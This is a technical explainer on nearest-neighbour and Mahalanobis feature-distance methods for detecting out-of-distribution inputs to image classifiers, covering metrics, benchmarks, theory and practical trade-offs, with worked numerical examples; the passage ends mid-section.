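# Nearest-Neighbour and Feature-Distance Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection, and the Limits of a Single Distance

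## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. One family of techniques, nearest-neighbour and feature-distance methods, compares a neural network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of the training data and flags the input when they are far apart. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and places the task beside several older problems with much the same aim, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition.

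A classifier trained only to distinguish horses from giraffes will label a photograph of an elephant as one or the other. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities for "horse" and "giraffe" add up to 1 whatever the photograph contains, so "neither" is not a possible output. If the elephant produces a logit of 6 for "horse" and 1 for "giraffe", the classifier outputs "horse" with probability 0.993. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists several existing animal classifiers, including SpeciesNet, which covers about 2,000 classes and was trained on more than 60 million images, and reports that none of them can detect an animal outside its training distribution.

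*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) points out that no training set for an added "other" class can cover all possible novel inputs, because their number is unlimited. This has led to interest in detectors that work from the familiar data alone.

### Kinds of novelty

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For the animal classifier, new photographs of horses and giraffes from the same cameras are ID, and photographs of elephants are OOD. Two different distributions can still overlap, and no method can tell which one produced an input that could have come from either. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition that excludes the overlap. For every fraction δ below 1,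 there must be a region of inputs and labels that holds more than δ of the OOD probability and no ID probability. This definition fits the paper's example, a car compared with a dataset of animals, better than it fits a photograph of a horse standing next to an elephant.

A semantic shift brings new classes, and a covariate shift changes the appearance of known ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In its examples, a system with no bicycle category faces a semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle, and a covariate shift when it operates at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. Similarly, for a classifier trained on daytime photos that include horses but not elephants, an elephant is a semantic shift, a horse on an infrared night camera is a covariate shift, and an elephant on that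 camera is both.

Whether a detector should flag the night-time horse depends on its use. According to Yang and colleagues, most work aims to detect only semantic shift, because a good classifier should still recognise a horse in poor light. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system should decline any input that departs from its training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on covariate shift even though they were designed to detect semantic shift, and that their performance drops significantly when the test includes familiar classes with a changed appearance. A detector meant to flag elephants may therefore also flag the night-time horse.

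Researchers also grade novelty by degree. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data (a zebra, for the horse and giraffe classifier) and far-OOD inputs plainly do not (a photograph of a house number). Where the line falls is less settled than the names suggest:

- *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a benchmark that many later papers use, counted a dataset as near if it differed only semantically, and as far if it also showed an obvious covariate shift.
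- In the later version, Zhang and colleagues sorted by image content where the training classes were few. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, they sorted by how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. On ImageNet, then, the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is partly true by construction.
- Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the distances between datasets with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text, and clustered the results into near, mid and far. One collection of house-number photographs came out as "mid" against some training sets and "far" against another.

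### From pixels to feature vectors

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The distance between two such images can be computed directly from these numbers, but it reflects little of their content. Moving a horse three pixels to the left changes many of the numbers, although the animal is the same. A grey horse and a grey elephant against the same dusty background may agree in most of their pixels. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that an input can differ little from the others in raw pixels and still differ greatly in the representation that a network has learned.

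That representation comes from the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a shorter list of numbers, its feature vector (also called an embedding). Detectors usually take the feature vector from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), a common image network called ResNet-18 reduces each 32-by-32 image to a feature vector of 512 numbers. The final layer of a standard classifier only computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, so training has to arrange the feature vectors in a way that lets weighted sums separate the classes. As a result, images of the same class tend to end up close together, wherever in the frame the animal stands.

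Every detector in this family assumes, as Sun and colleagues state explicitly, that OOD inputs are relatively far from the ID data in feature space. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a network only to separate its own classes does not encourage it to learn what separates them from everything else. For example, if the animal classifier relies on neck length, it can tell a horse from a giraffe, but it will place an elephant, whose neck is short, among the horses in feature space.

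Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified and has no easy fix, though they grant that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the milder claim that distance works well on far-OOD inputs but less well on near-OOD ones. Both positions imply that the assumption has to be checked for each network and each kind of novelty, because success on one kind, such as house numbers, is weak evidence of success on another, such as zebras.

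### Score, threshold, flag

The procedure is the same for any distance. First, the encoder turns the training data into feature vectors, and the detector stores either these vectors, as a reference set, or a statistical summary of them. A new input *x* then goes through the same encoder, and the detector computes a novelty score *s*(*x*), which is higher the less *x* resembles the training data. The score might be the distance to the *k*-th nearest vector in the reference set (the k-NN distance), or the distance to a mean, rescaled by how much the training data vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The detector flags *x* as novel if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold λ.

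The threshold λ comes from ID data alone. As Sun and colleagues describe, it is usually set so that the detector accepts a high share of ID inputs, for example 95%. With 1,000 ID scores in ascending order, λ is the 950th. This method needs no elephants or other novel inputs, which nobody can collect in advance. However, it controls only one of the two possible errors. The detector will wrongly flag about 5% of future horses and giraffes, provided they resemble the ones used to set λ, but it could miss any share of the elephants.

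Other settings are sometimes chosen using OOD data. Liang and colleagues tuned two parameters of their method on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset in the test. Zhang and colleagues believe that tuning on test data leads to overoptimistic results, and their benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

Other detectors compute their scores from the classifier's outputs instead of from distances. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the simplest of these scores, the maximum softmax probability. A low value suggests that the input is OOD. The energy score is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and it keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For one pair of images in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020),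 the maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 for the ID image and 0.99 for the OOD image, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the false alarm rate

Three numbers summarise how well a novelty score separates ID from OOD inputs. The invented scores below are enough to compute all three by hand. Each column is in ascending order, and the last column shows how many of the ten ID scores are below the OOD score in the same row.

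| ID score | OOD score | ID scores below this OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 17 | 22 | 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. Ten OOD and ten ID scores make 100 pairs. The last column adds up to 91, so the AUROC is 91%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but less informative about how a particular detector will behave in use.

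The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the threshold. With λ at 12, the detector flags one of the ten ID inputs, the one that scored 17, so the false alarm rate is 10%. When OOD inputs are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show elephants, a 5% false alarm rate on the other 990 yields about 50 false alarms and at most 10 real detections.

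FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With ten ID inputs, no threshold accepts exactly 95%, so the lowest one that accepts at least that share must accept all ten, and λ is 17. Six OOD inputs score below this (9, 11, 13, 14, 15 and 16), so FPR95 is 60%. This is poor compared with the AUROC of 91%, mostly because of the one horse that scored 17. If it had scored 12.5, the AUROC would have risen only to 95%, but FPR95 would have dropped to 20%. Real test sets have thousands of ID inputs, so one image matters much less, but FPR95 still depends on the most unusual few per cent of the ID data.

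FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", a name that often confuses readers because most people would take a false positive to be a false alarm. Here the positives are the ID inputs, so a true positive is a horse that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an elephant that it accepts, which is a missed detection. Liang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues define the measure this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives instead, so their FPR95, read literally, is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With the scores in the table, the detector has to flag every input scoring 9 or more to catch at least 95% of the OOD inputs. Three of the ten ID inputs are then flagged, so FPR95 is 30% rather than 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as the direction of the score is reversed when the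 labels are swapped.

### The usual test sets

A test normally takes one whole dataset as ID and several others, with no classes in common, as OOD. A handful of names recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 pixels square, in ten everyday classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, from the same source, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.
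- SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.
- Textures consists of close-up surface patterns.
- Places365 consists of scenes, such as landscapes and rooms.
- OpenOOD is a benchmark that combines these and other datasets under fixed rules. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), and its far-OOD sets are SVHN, Textures, Places365 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

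Datasets built for other purposes sometimes share classes with the ID data. The OpenOOD benchmark leaves out 1,203 images of Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 of Places365 because their content overlaps with CIFAR. A subtler problem is that an OOD set can contain artifacts that make it easy to detect. Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN, their refinement of the maximum softmax probability, cut FPR95 from 33.6% to 3.8% on a resized version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, with CIFAR-10 as ID. Zhang and colleagues later excluded the resized LSUN from their benchmark, saying that obvious artifacts in its images make detection trivial. On the datasets they kept, the plain maximum softmax probability reaches an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD and 90.7% on far-OOD inputs with CIFAR-10 as ID, and 76.0% and 85.2% with ImageNet as ID.

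## The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The simplest detector in this family stores the feature vectors of the training data and measures the distance from a new input's feature vector to the *k*-th nearest of them. A small distance means the training data are dense around that point, and a large one means they are sparse.

The idea is older than its use with image classifiers. Angiulli and Pizzuti scored outliers by the distance to their nearest neighbours in 2002, and Bergman and colleagues applied the method to neural features in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020). In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors* (2020), Philipsen and Moeslund trained a network to compress and reconstruct three-dimensional scans as part of work on slaughterhouse automation. The network's error on a new scan rose with the distance to the nearest training scan in feature space, so they proposed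 that a machine should ask a person for help when this distance exceeds a threshold.

In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied the method to classifiers with many classes and described their work as the first study of it for OOD detection. Kuan and Mueller (2022) recommended nearly the same score in *Back to the Basics* and wrote that they were unsure why recent work on images had overlooked it.

### The algorithm

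Sun and colleagues' version has six steps:

1. Pass every training image through the encoder and keep its feature vector.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1. These *n* vectors are the reference set.
3. Compute the feature vector of the new input and divide it by its length too.
4. Measure the Euclidean distance from this vector to every vector in the reference set, and sort the distances.
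5. Take the *k*-th smallest as the novelty score *r*.
6. Flag the input if *r* exceeds a threshold λ that accepts 95% of ID data.

Steps 2 and 3 discard the feature norm, which would otherwise distort the distances badly.

For example, suppose the reference set contains six unit vectors in the plane, with horses at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and giraffes at 90, 100 and 110 degrees. With *k* = 2, a test vector's score is its distance to the second-nearest of these. Two unit vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. A test vector at 15 degrees is 5 degrees from its two nearest neighbours, at 10 and 20 degrees, so its score is 2 sin(2.5°) = 0.087. A test vector at 55 degrees is 35 degrees from its two nearest neighbours, at 20 and 90 degrees, so its score is 2 sin(17.5°) = 0.601.

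The vector at 55 degrees lies halfway between the two groups, in the same direction as the average of all six. A detector that measured the distance to that average would therefore rank the two test vectors the wrong way round, with 0.300 for the vector at 55 degrees and 0.646 for the one at 15. The k-NN distance avoids this mistake without any information about the number or shape of the groups.

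The threshold λ can be set from held-out ID images or from the reference set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the reference set, setting λ from the *k*-th neighbour distances of its vectors. In the example, the reference vectors at 10 and 100 degrees each have their two nearest neighbours 10 degrees away, so they score 0.174. The other four score 0.347. A threshold of 0.347 accepts all six reference vectors and the test vector at 15 degrees, and flags the test vector at 55 degrees.

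Setting λ from the training images can cause two problems. Every reference vector is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so code that doesn't exclude it will return the (*k* − 1)-th neighbour and set λ too low. The encoder has also been fitted to these images, so new horses may land a little further out than the old ones, which may make the false alarm rate higher than intended. Using held-out images avoids both problems.

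Some papers use cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, instead of Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, twice the cosine distance, so both distances give the same order of neighbours and the same ranking of test inputs by *k*-th distance.

### Why the distance estimates density

Suppose that the ID data have density *f* at some point on the unit sphere in *m* dimensions. The surface of the sphere has *m* − 1 dimensions, just as a circle in the plane is a curve. A small ball of radius *r* around the point therefore cuts out a patch of surface with an area of about *c* · rᵐ⁻¹, where *c* is a constant, and a random ID vector falls in that patch with a probability of about *f* · *c* · rᵐ⁻¹. The share of reference vectors in the patch is *k*/*n*, because *r* is by definition the radius that just takes in *k* of them. Equating the two gives

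*f* ≈ *k* / (*n* · *c* · rᵐ⁻¹).

With *k*, *n* and *m* fixed, a larger *r* means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on the distance is also a threshold on the estimated density. On the circle, *m* − 1 is 1 and *c* is 2, since the patch extends a distance *r* to each side. The estimate is 2/(6 × 2 × 0.087) = 1.91 at 15 degrees and 0.28 at 55 degrees. Data spread evenly round the circle would have a density of 1/(2π), or 0.16.

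Sun and colleagues cite a result that bounds the estimate's average error by the sum of two terms, (*k*/*n*)^(1/(*m*−1)) and √(1/*k*). The first grows with *k* because a ball containing more neighbours is less local. The second shrinks with *k* because a count of more points is less noisy. For their CIFAR-10 detector, with *k* = 50, *n* = 50,000 and *m* = 512, the first term is 0.987 and the second is 0.14. Halving the first term by adding data would take about 2⁵¹¹ times as many images, so the guarantee holds in the limit but gives no assurance for a dataset of any realistic size.

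The problem is probably less severe than this, because feature vectors tend to vary along far fewer than 512 directions, and the relevant exponent is the number of directions in which they vary. A detector also needs only the order of the densities. Their values would be of little use anyway, because with an exponent of 511, a 1% increase in distance divides the estimated density by about 160.

### The theorem and its premise

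Sun and colleagues use the density estimate to connect their detector to the best possible one. Let *f*(*z*) be the density of ID data at a feature vector *z*, *g*(*z*) the density of OOD data, and ε the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input at *z* is ID is

P(ID | *z*) = (1 − ε) *f*(*z*) / [(1 − ε) *f*(*z*) + ε *g*(*z*)].

A Bayes-optimal rule accepts the input if this probability is at least some level β. The difficulty is that nobody knows *g*. Sun and colleagues assume that OOD data have the same density *c*₀ everywhere in the region where ID density is low, and never appear where it is high. In the high-density region *g* is then zero, the probability is 1, and the rule accepts. In the low-density region, rearranging P(ID | *z*) ≥ β gives

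*f*(*z*) ≥ β ε *c*₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].

The right-hand side is constant, so the optimal rule is a threshold on the ID density. Replacing *f* by its k-NN estimate turns this into a threshold on the distance, λ = [(1 − β)(1 − ε) *k* / (β ε *c* *n* *c*₀)]^(1/(*m*−1)). By the theorem, the k-NN detector with this λ accepts exactly the same inputs as the Bayes rule computed from the estimated densities.

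The proof sets the edge of the OOD region at the density where the detector starts to reject, a value "chosen to satisfy the theorem". This apparent circularity does little harm, because any other edge would also give a single threshold on *f*, only at a different height. A more practical limit is that λ depends on ε and *c*₀, which are unknown in use. The theorem shows that some threshold on the distance is optimal, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data may not be the optimal one.

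The argument depends mainly on the assumption that OOD data are spread evenly. Take equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and β = 0.5, so the optimal rule accepts an input wherever the ID density *f* is at least the OOD density *g*. Suppose zebras cluster near the horses, where *f* is 0.2 and *g* is 1.0, while horses photographed from above fall in a sparser region, where *f* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.01. The optimal rule flags the first region and accepts the second. A threshold on ID density cannot do this, because any threshold that flags the zebras at 0.2 also flags the horses at 0.05.

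Benchmarks suggest that real OOD data often resemble the zebras. If OOD data were evenly spread and the density estimate were good, no other score computed from the same unit vectors could beat the k-NN distance. Yet with ImageNet as ID, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 71.1% for k-NN and 76.0% for the maximum softmax probability, which the network computes from the same layer. The softmax also depends on the feature norm, which k-NN discards, so either at least one of the theorem's conditions fails there or the norm matters a good deal.

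*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct case. It collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show no ImageNet class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. People accepted these images when ImageNet was first assembled, so the images are far from evenly spread over the regions that ImageNet leaves empty. Across 30 classifiers and 21 detectors, including k-NN, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%.

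### The results of 2022 and k-NN's later standing

Sun and colleagues compared the k-NN distance with the Mahalanobis distance on the same trained network, so that only the distance differed. The averages below cover five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| ID data and network | FPR95, k-NN | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, k-NN | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.15% | 37.94% | 94.55% | 86.50% |
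| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.68% | 87.43% | 84.37% | 55.47% |

The four k-NN results they report for ImageNet average 54.4% rather than 54.68%, a difference too small to affect the comparison. When they repeated the ImageNet test with a vision transformer, a different type of network, FPR95 averaged 38.0% for k-NN and 63.2% for Mahalanobis. Contrastive training, which groups the images of a class more tightly, improved detection with both distances, and k-NN still performed better.

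The ImageNet margin is less impressive than it looks, because the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 55% is close to guessing and almost any working detector would have beaten it. On the same network, the energy score had a worse FPR95 than k-NN, at 58.41%, but a better AUROC, at 86.17%. The 2022 results therefore establish that k-NN beat the Mahalanobis distance in its usual form at the time, but not that k-NN was the best detector for ImageNet.

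The absolute error rates may also be too high. *In or Out?* (2023) found that common OOD test sets for ImageNet contain ID images, and that many detectors work better than previously thought when accepting these images isn't counted as a mistake. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that one cleaned test set started with 400 images drawn from Places, one of the sets in the 2022 average, and had 153 left after those containing an ImageNet object were removed. Both distances were tested on the same contaminated images, so their order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

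Later comparisons rank k-NN high on small datasets and in the middle on large ones. Zhang and colleagues found it the best of the detectors that need no special training on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 90.6% against 88.0% for the maximum softmax probability. They saw no clear advantage on large datasets and concluded that no method is best everywhere. In the ImageNet results reported in *OODD* (2025), k-NN had a slightly higher (worse) FPR95 than the energy score on near-OOD inputs (70.9% against 68.6%) and a lower one on far-OOD inputs (34.1% against 38.4%).

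Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared 12 detectors in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, including their own new detector, which came first on two of the three in-distribution datasets. The ImageNet figures are averages over three types of network.

| ID data | k-NN's mean FPR95 | Rank of 12 | k-NN's mean AUROC | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.5% | 2 | 92.2% | 4 |
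| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 9 | 81.7% | 2 |
| ImageNet | 53.3% | 7 | 79.1% | 9 |

Ranking detectors by one number can be misleading. In the CIFAR-100 row, k-NN comes second or ninth depending on the measure. The authors chose *k* using images of pure random noise, which may not have given the best value for photographs.

In the ImageNet comparison, a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance came second, with a mean FPR95 of 45.1%, reversing the order of 2022. Two other studies found similar results. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared detectors, including k-NN, on many networks and found the lowest mean FPR95 for Mahalanobis variants that rescale the feature vectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a detector from the Mahalanobis family performed best on six of the eight networks in their main test. Much of k-NN's early lead seems to have come from weaknesses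 in how people then computed the Mahalanobis distance.

### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of *k* between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values equal 1% of the training images in a class for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 per class, 40% for CIFAR-100, which has 500, and nearly 80% for ImageNet, which has about 1,280.

If *k* exceeds the number of images in a class, the *k*-th neighbour has to come from another class, and the score then measures how far apart the classes are. For example, the six vectors on the circle include fewer than four horses, so with *k* = 4 the fourth neighbour of the test horse at 15 degrees is the giraffe at 90 degrees, which gives a score of 1.218. The novel input at 55 degrees has its fourth neighbour only 45 degrees away and scores 0.765, which makes it look more familiar than the horse.

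Real classes are seldom equal in size. If the animal classifier had 4,000 training photographs of horses and 40 of giraffes, then with *k* = 50 the last of every giraffe's neighbours would come from other classes, and giraffes could account for most of the false alarms. A smaller *k* would reduce this problem but make the score noisier.

A common variant replaces the *k*-th distance with the mean distance to all *k* neighbours. Kuan and Mueller use this mean, with cosine distance. Sun and colleagues found that the two performed about equally in their ImageNet test, and preferred the *k*-th distance for its simpler link to the theory. Both are called "kNN" in the literature, and *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the method of Sun and colleagues as an average. The same paper tests a version that searches only among training images of the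 class that the network predicts. Images from other classes then cannot reduce the distance, but the choice of *k* becomes even more sensitive to class size.

A value of *k* that suits one encoder may not suit another. Kuan and Mueller call their results quite stable over the choice of *k*, but their tables show this for only one of their two networks. With a Swin Transformer, going from 5 neighbours to 100 never changed the AUROC by more than 0.4 percentage points. With a ResNet-50, the same change lowered the AUROC from 80.9% to 76.9% when CIFAR-100 was ID and CIFAR-10 was OOD, and from 95.1% to 91.1% when the network had been trained on items of clothing and the OOD images were handwritten digits. Sun and colleagues had chosen 200 neighbours for CIFAR-100, twice the number that did worst with the ResNet-50, though they used the *k*-th distance and a differently trained network.

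### Memory and sampling

A k-NN detector has to keep its reference set for as long as it is in use. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50 that is 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, and at four bytes per number they take up

1,280,000 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 10.5 GB.

The network has 25.6 million parameters, which take about 0.1 GB at four bytes each, so the detector needs roughly a hundred times as much memory as the classifier. For CIFAR-10, the stored vectors take only 0.1 GB, since there are 50,000 of them with 512 numbers each.

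An exact search computes 1.28 million distances per image, but graphics processors do this quickly. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with the search and 7.0 without it, while their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8. Pasarkar and Dieng nevertheless count the search as a significant overhead, and it could be one on slower hardware or with a larger reference set. Approximate search, which Kuan and Mueller used, saves time by comparing the input with only some of the stored vectors, so it may occasionally miss a true neighbour. It doesn't save memory unless the software also compresses the vectors.

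The easiest remedy for both is to discard most of the reference set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10, the average FPR95 was 54.32%, against 54.68% with the full set. The smaller set takes up about 0.1 GB of memory, and searching it added no measurable time. This works because the density formula contains *k* and *n* only as the ratio *k*/*n*, so dividing both by 100 makes the measured distance noisier but leaves its expected value almost unchanged. The best *k* fell by the same factor as the sample for the same reason.

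However, an average over a whole test set can hide errors caused by keeping only a small sample of the training data. Suppose 30 training photographs show horses lying down and form a small, separate group in feature space. A random 1% sample has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none of them, and the detector would then probably flag every horse that is lying down. If such horses are rare, the overall false alarm rate will barely rise. Sampling each class separately keeps small classes represented but can still miss small groups within a class.

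### Stray and mislabelled items in the reference set

Large training sets contain mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and they identified 655 validation images, 1.3% of the set, that belong to no ImageNet class. If the training set has the same proportion, about 17,000 of its images belong to no class. These images affect the k-NN distance very differently from images that merely have the wrong label.

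Wrong labels don't directly affect the score, because it doesn't use labels. A photograph of a horse labelled "giraffe" is still an example of familiar data. Wrong labels do affect the variant that searches only within the predicted class, and they can affect the score indirectly if the encoder is trained on them.

A stray is a photograph that should not be in the reference set, such as an elephant in the folder of horses. With *k* = 1, this single photograph makes every elephant that lands near it look familiar. If one stray vector is added to the circle at 55 degrees, the test vector at 55 degrees has a nearest neighbour at distance 0, so with *k* = 1 it scores 0 and passes. With *k* = 2, the score stays at 0.601 because the second-nearest neighbour is still 35 degrees away. In general, it would take *k* strays at the same spot to lower the score to 0. The mean of *k* distances offers less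 protection, since with *k* = 2 one stray halves it from 0.601 to 0.301.

Strays can make up the *k* nearest neighbours of a new image only if enough of them are alike. The 655 strays in the validation set belong to 522 different classes, so most kinds occur once. The training set is about 26 times as large, so if the same kinds occur there at the same rate, it would contain about 30 examples of each. That is enough to fill the ten nearest neighbours of a new tayra, but far too few to fill a thousand. Random sampling removes strays in about the same proportion as other images, so *k* = 10 in a 1% sample gives about the same protection as *k* = 1,000 in the full set.

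A larger *k* cannot correct the effect that strays had on the encoder during training. An encoder trained on elephants labelled "horse" learns to place elephants among the horses, so a new elephant will have a thousand real horses as neighbours. Removing the strays from the reference set after training does not change the encoder.

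## Distances to a fitted model of the training data

A detector can summarise the training vectors, for example by their average and spread, instead of keeping the whole reference set as k-NN does. It then measures how far a new input lies from this summary, usually with the Mahalanobis distance.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Suppose the feature vectors of horses have two uncorrelated components, each with mean 0, and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. But the first is one standard deviation away, like many ordinary horses, and the second is six, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 6.

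The general formula for a feature vector *z* is

D²(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In the example, Σ has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so D² is 3²/9 = 1 for the first point and 3²/0.25 = 36 for the second. When features are correlated, the formula does the same thing along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions in which the training data vary without correlation. It divides the squared deviation along each eigenvector by the variance in that direction (the eigenvalue) and adds up the results.

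*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) turned this distance into a detector for neural networks. The method computes a mean μⱼ for each class *j* but only one covariance matrix, the average of (*z* − μⱼ)(*z* − μⱼ)ᵀ over all training vectors, where μⱼ is the mean of each vector's own class. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, minⱼ Dⱼ²(*z*), and squaring doesn't change the order of the scores.

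The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. A ResNet-50 has more features than ImageNet has training images per class, so the vectors of a single class would not vary in at least 769 directions, and a covariance matrix with zero variance in any direction has no inverse. Pooling all 1.28 million images avoids this problem.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD:

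| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With altered inputs | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The distance alone did much worse than ODIN, so the method's success on this test came largely from two additions. One changes every pixel slightly in the direction that shortens the distance, which separates ID from OOD images better. The other takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers, with weights fitted to validation samples. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that later work has moved to the penultimate layer alone, so "Mahalanobis" in a recent comparison usually means something closer to the third row than the last.

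### The Gaussian assumption

If the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the covariance Σ, the logarithm of class j's density at *z* is a constant minus Dⱼ²(*z*)/2. The constant is the same for every class, so a single threshold on the distance to the nearest mean is also a threshold on the highest class density.

Lee and colleagues support the assumption with a theoretical argument. When classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' theorem gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But many other distributions give the same form. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of *z* does not change the form, because the common factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. That factor matters for novelty detection because it helps determine where the training data are dense.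 Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance separate the classes, but little evidence of how well the Gaussians fit the sparse outskirts of each class, where a novelty detector sets its threshold.

Sun and colleagues tested the assumption with the Henze-Zirkler test, which checks whether multivariate data are Gaussian, and rejected normality for the feature vectors of each class at the 5% level. But a test on thousands of vectors can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter, so this result alone doesn't explain why the detector fails on some networks.

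Müller and Hein's evidence is more useful because it relates the size of the departure from the model's assumptions to performance. For a Gaussian with many features, the feature norm should stay close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. In a SwinV2 transformer, the norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes, while in a vision transformer they were roughly as expected for a Gaussian. In a typical direction, the variances of individual classes differed from the shared variance by about 50% in the SwinV2 and about 20% in the vision transformer. On NINCO, an OOD set that its makers checked for ImageNet objects, FPR95 was 58.2% for the SwinV2 and 31.3% for the vision transformer, even though the SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

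### Small variances and too little data

Inverting Σ turns small variances into large weights. Suppose the horse vectors have a third feature with a variance of 0.0001, perhaps because the network hardly uses it. A horse at (3, 0, 0.05) then has a squared distance of 1 + 0.05²/0.0001 = 26, and the deviation of 0.05 in the third feature contributes 25 of that. Rounding errors or noise in such a feature can outweigh all the other features, and Sun and colleagues give this numerical instability as one reason to prefer k-NN.

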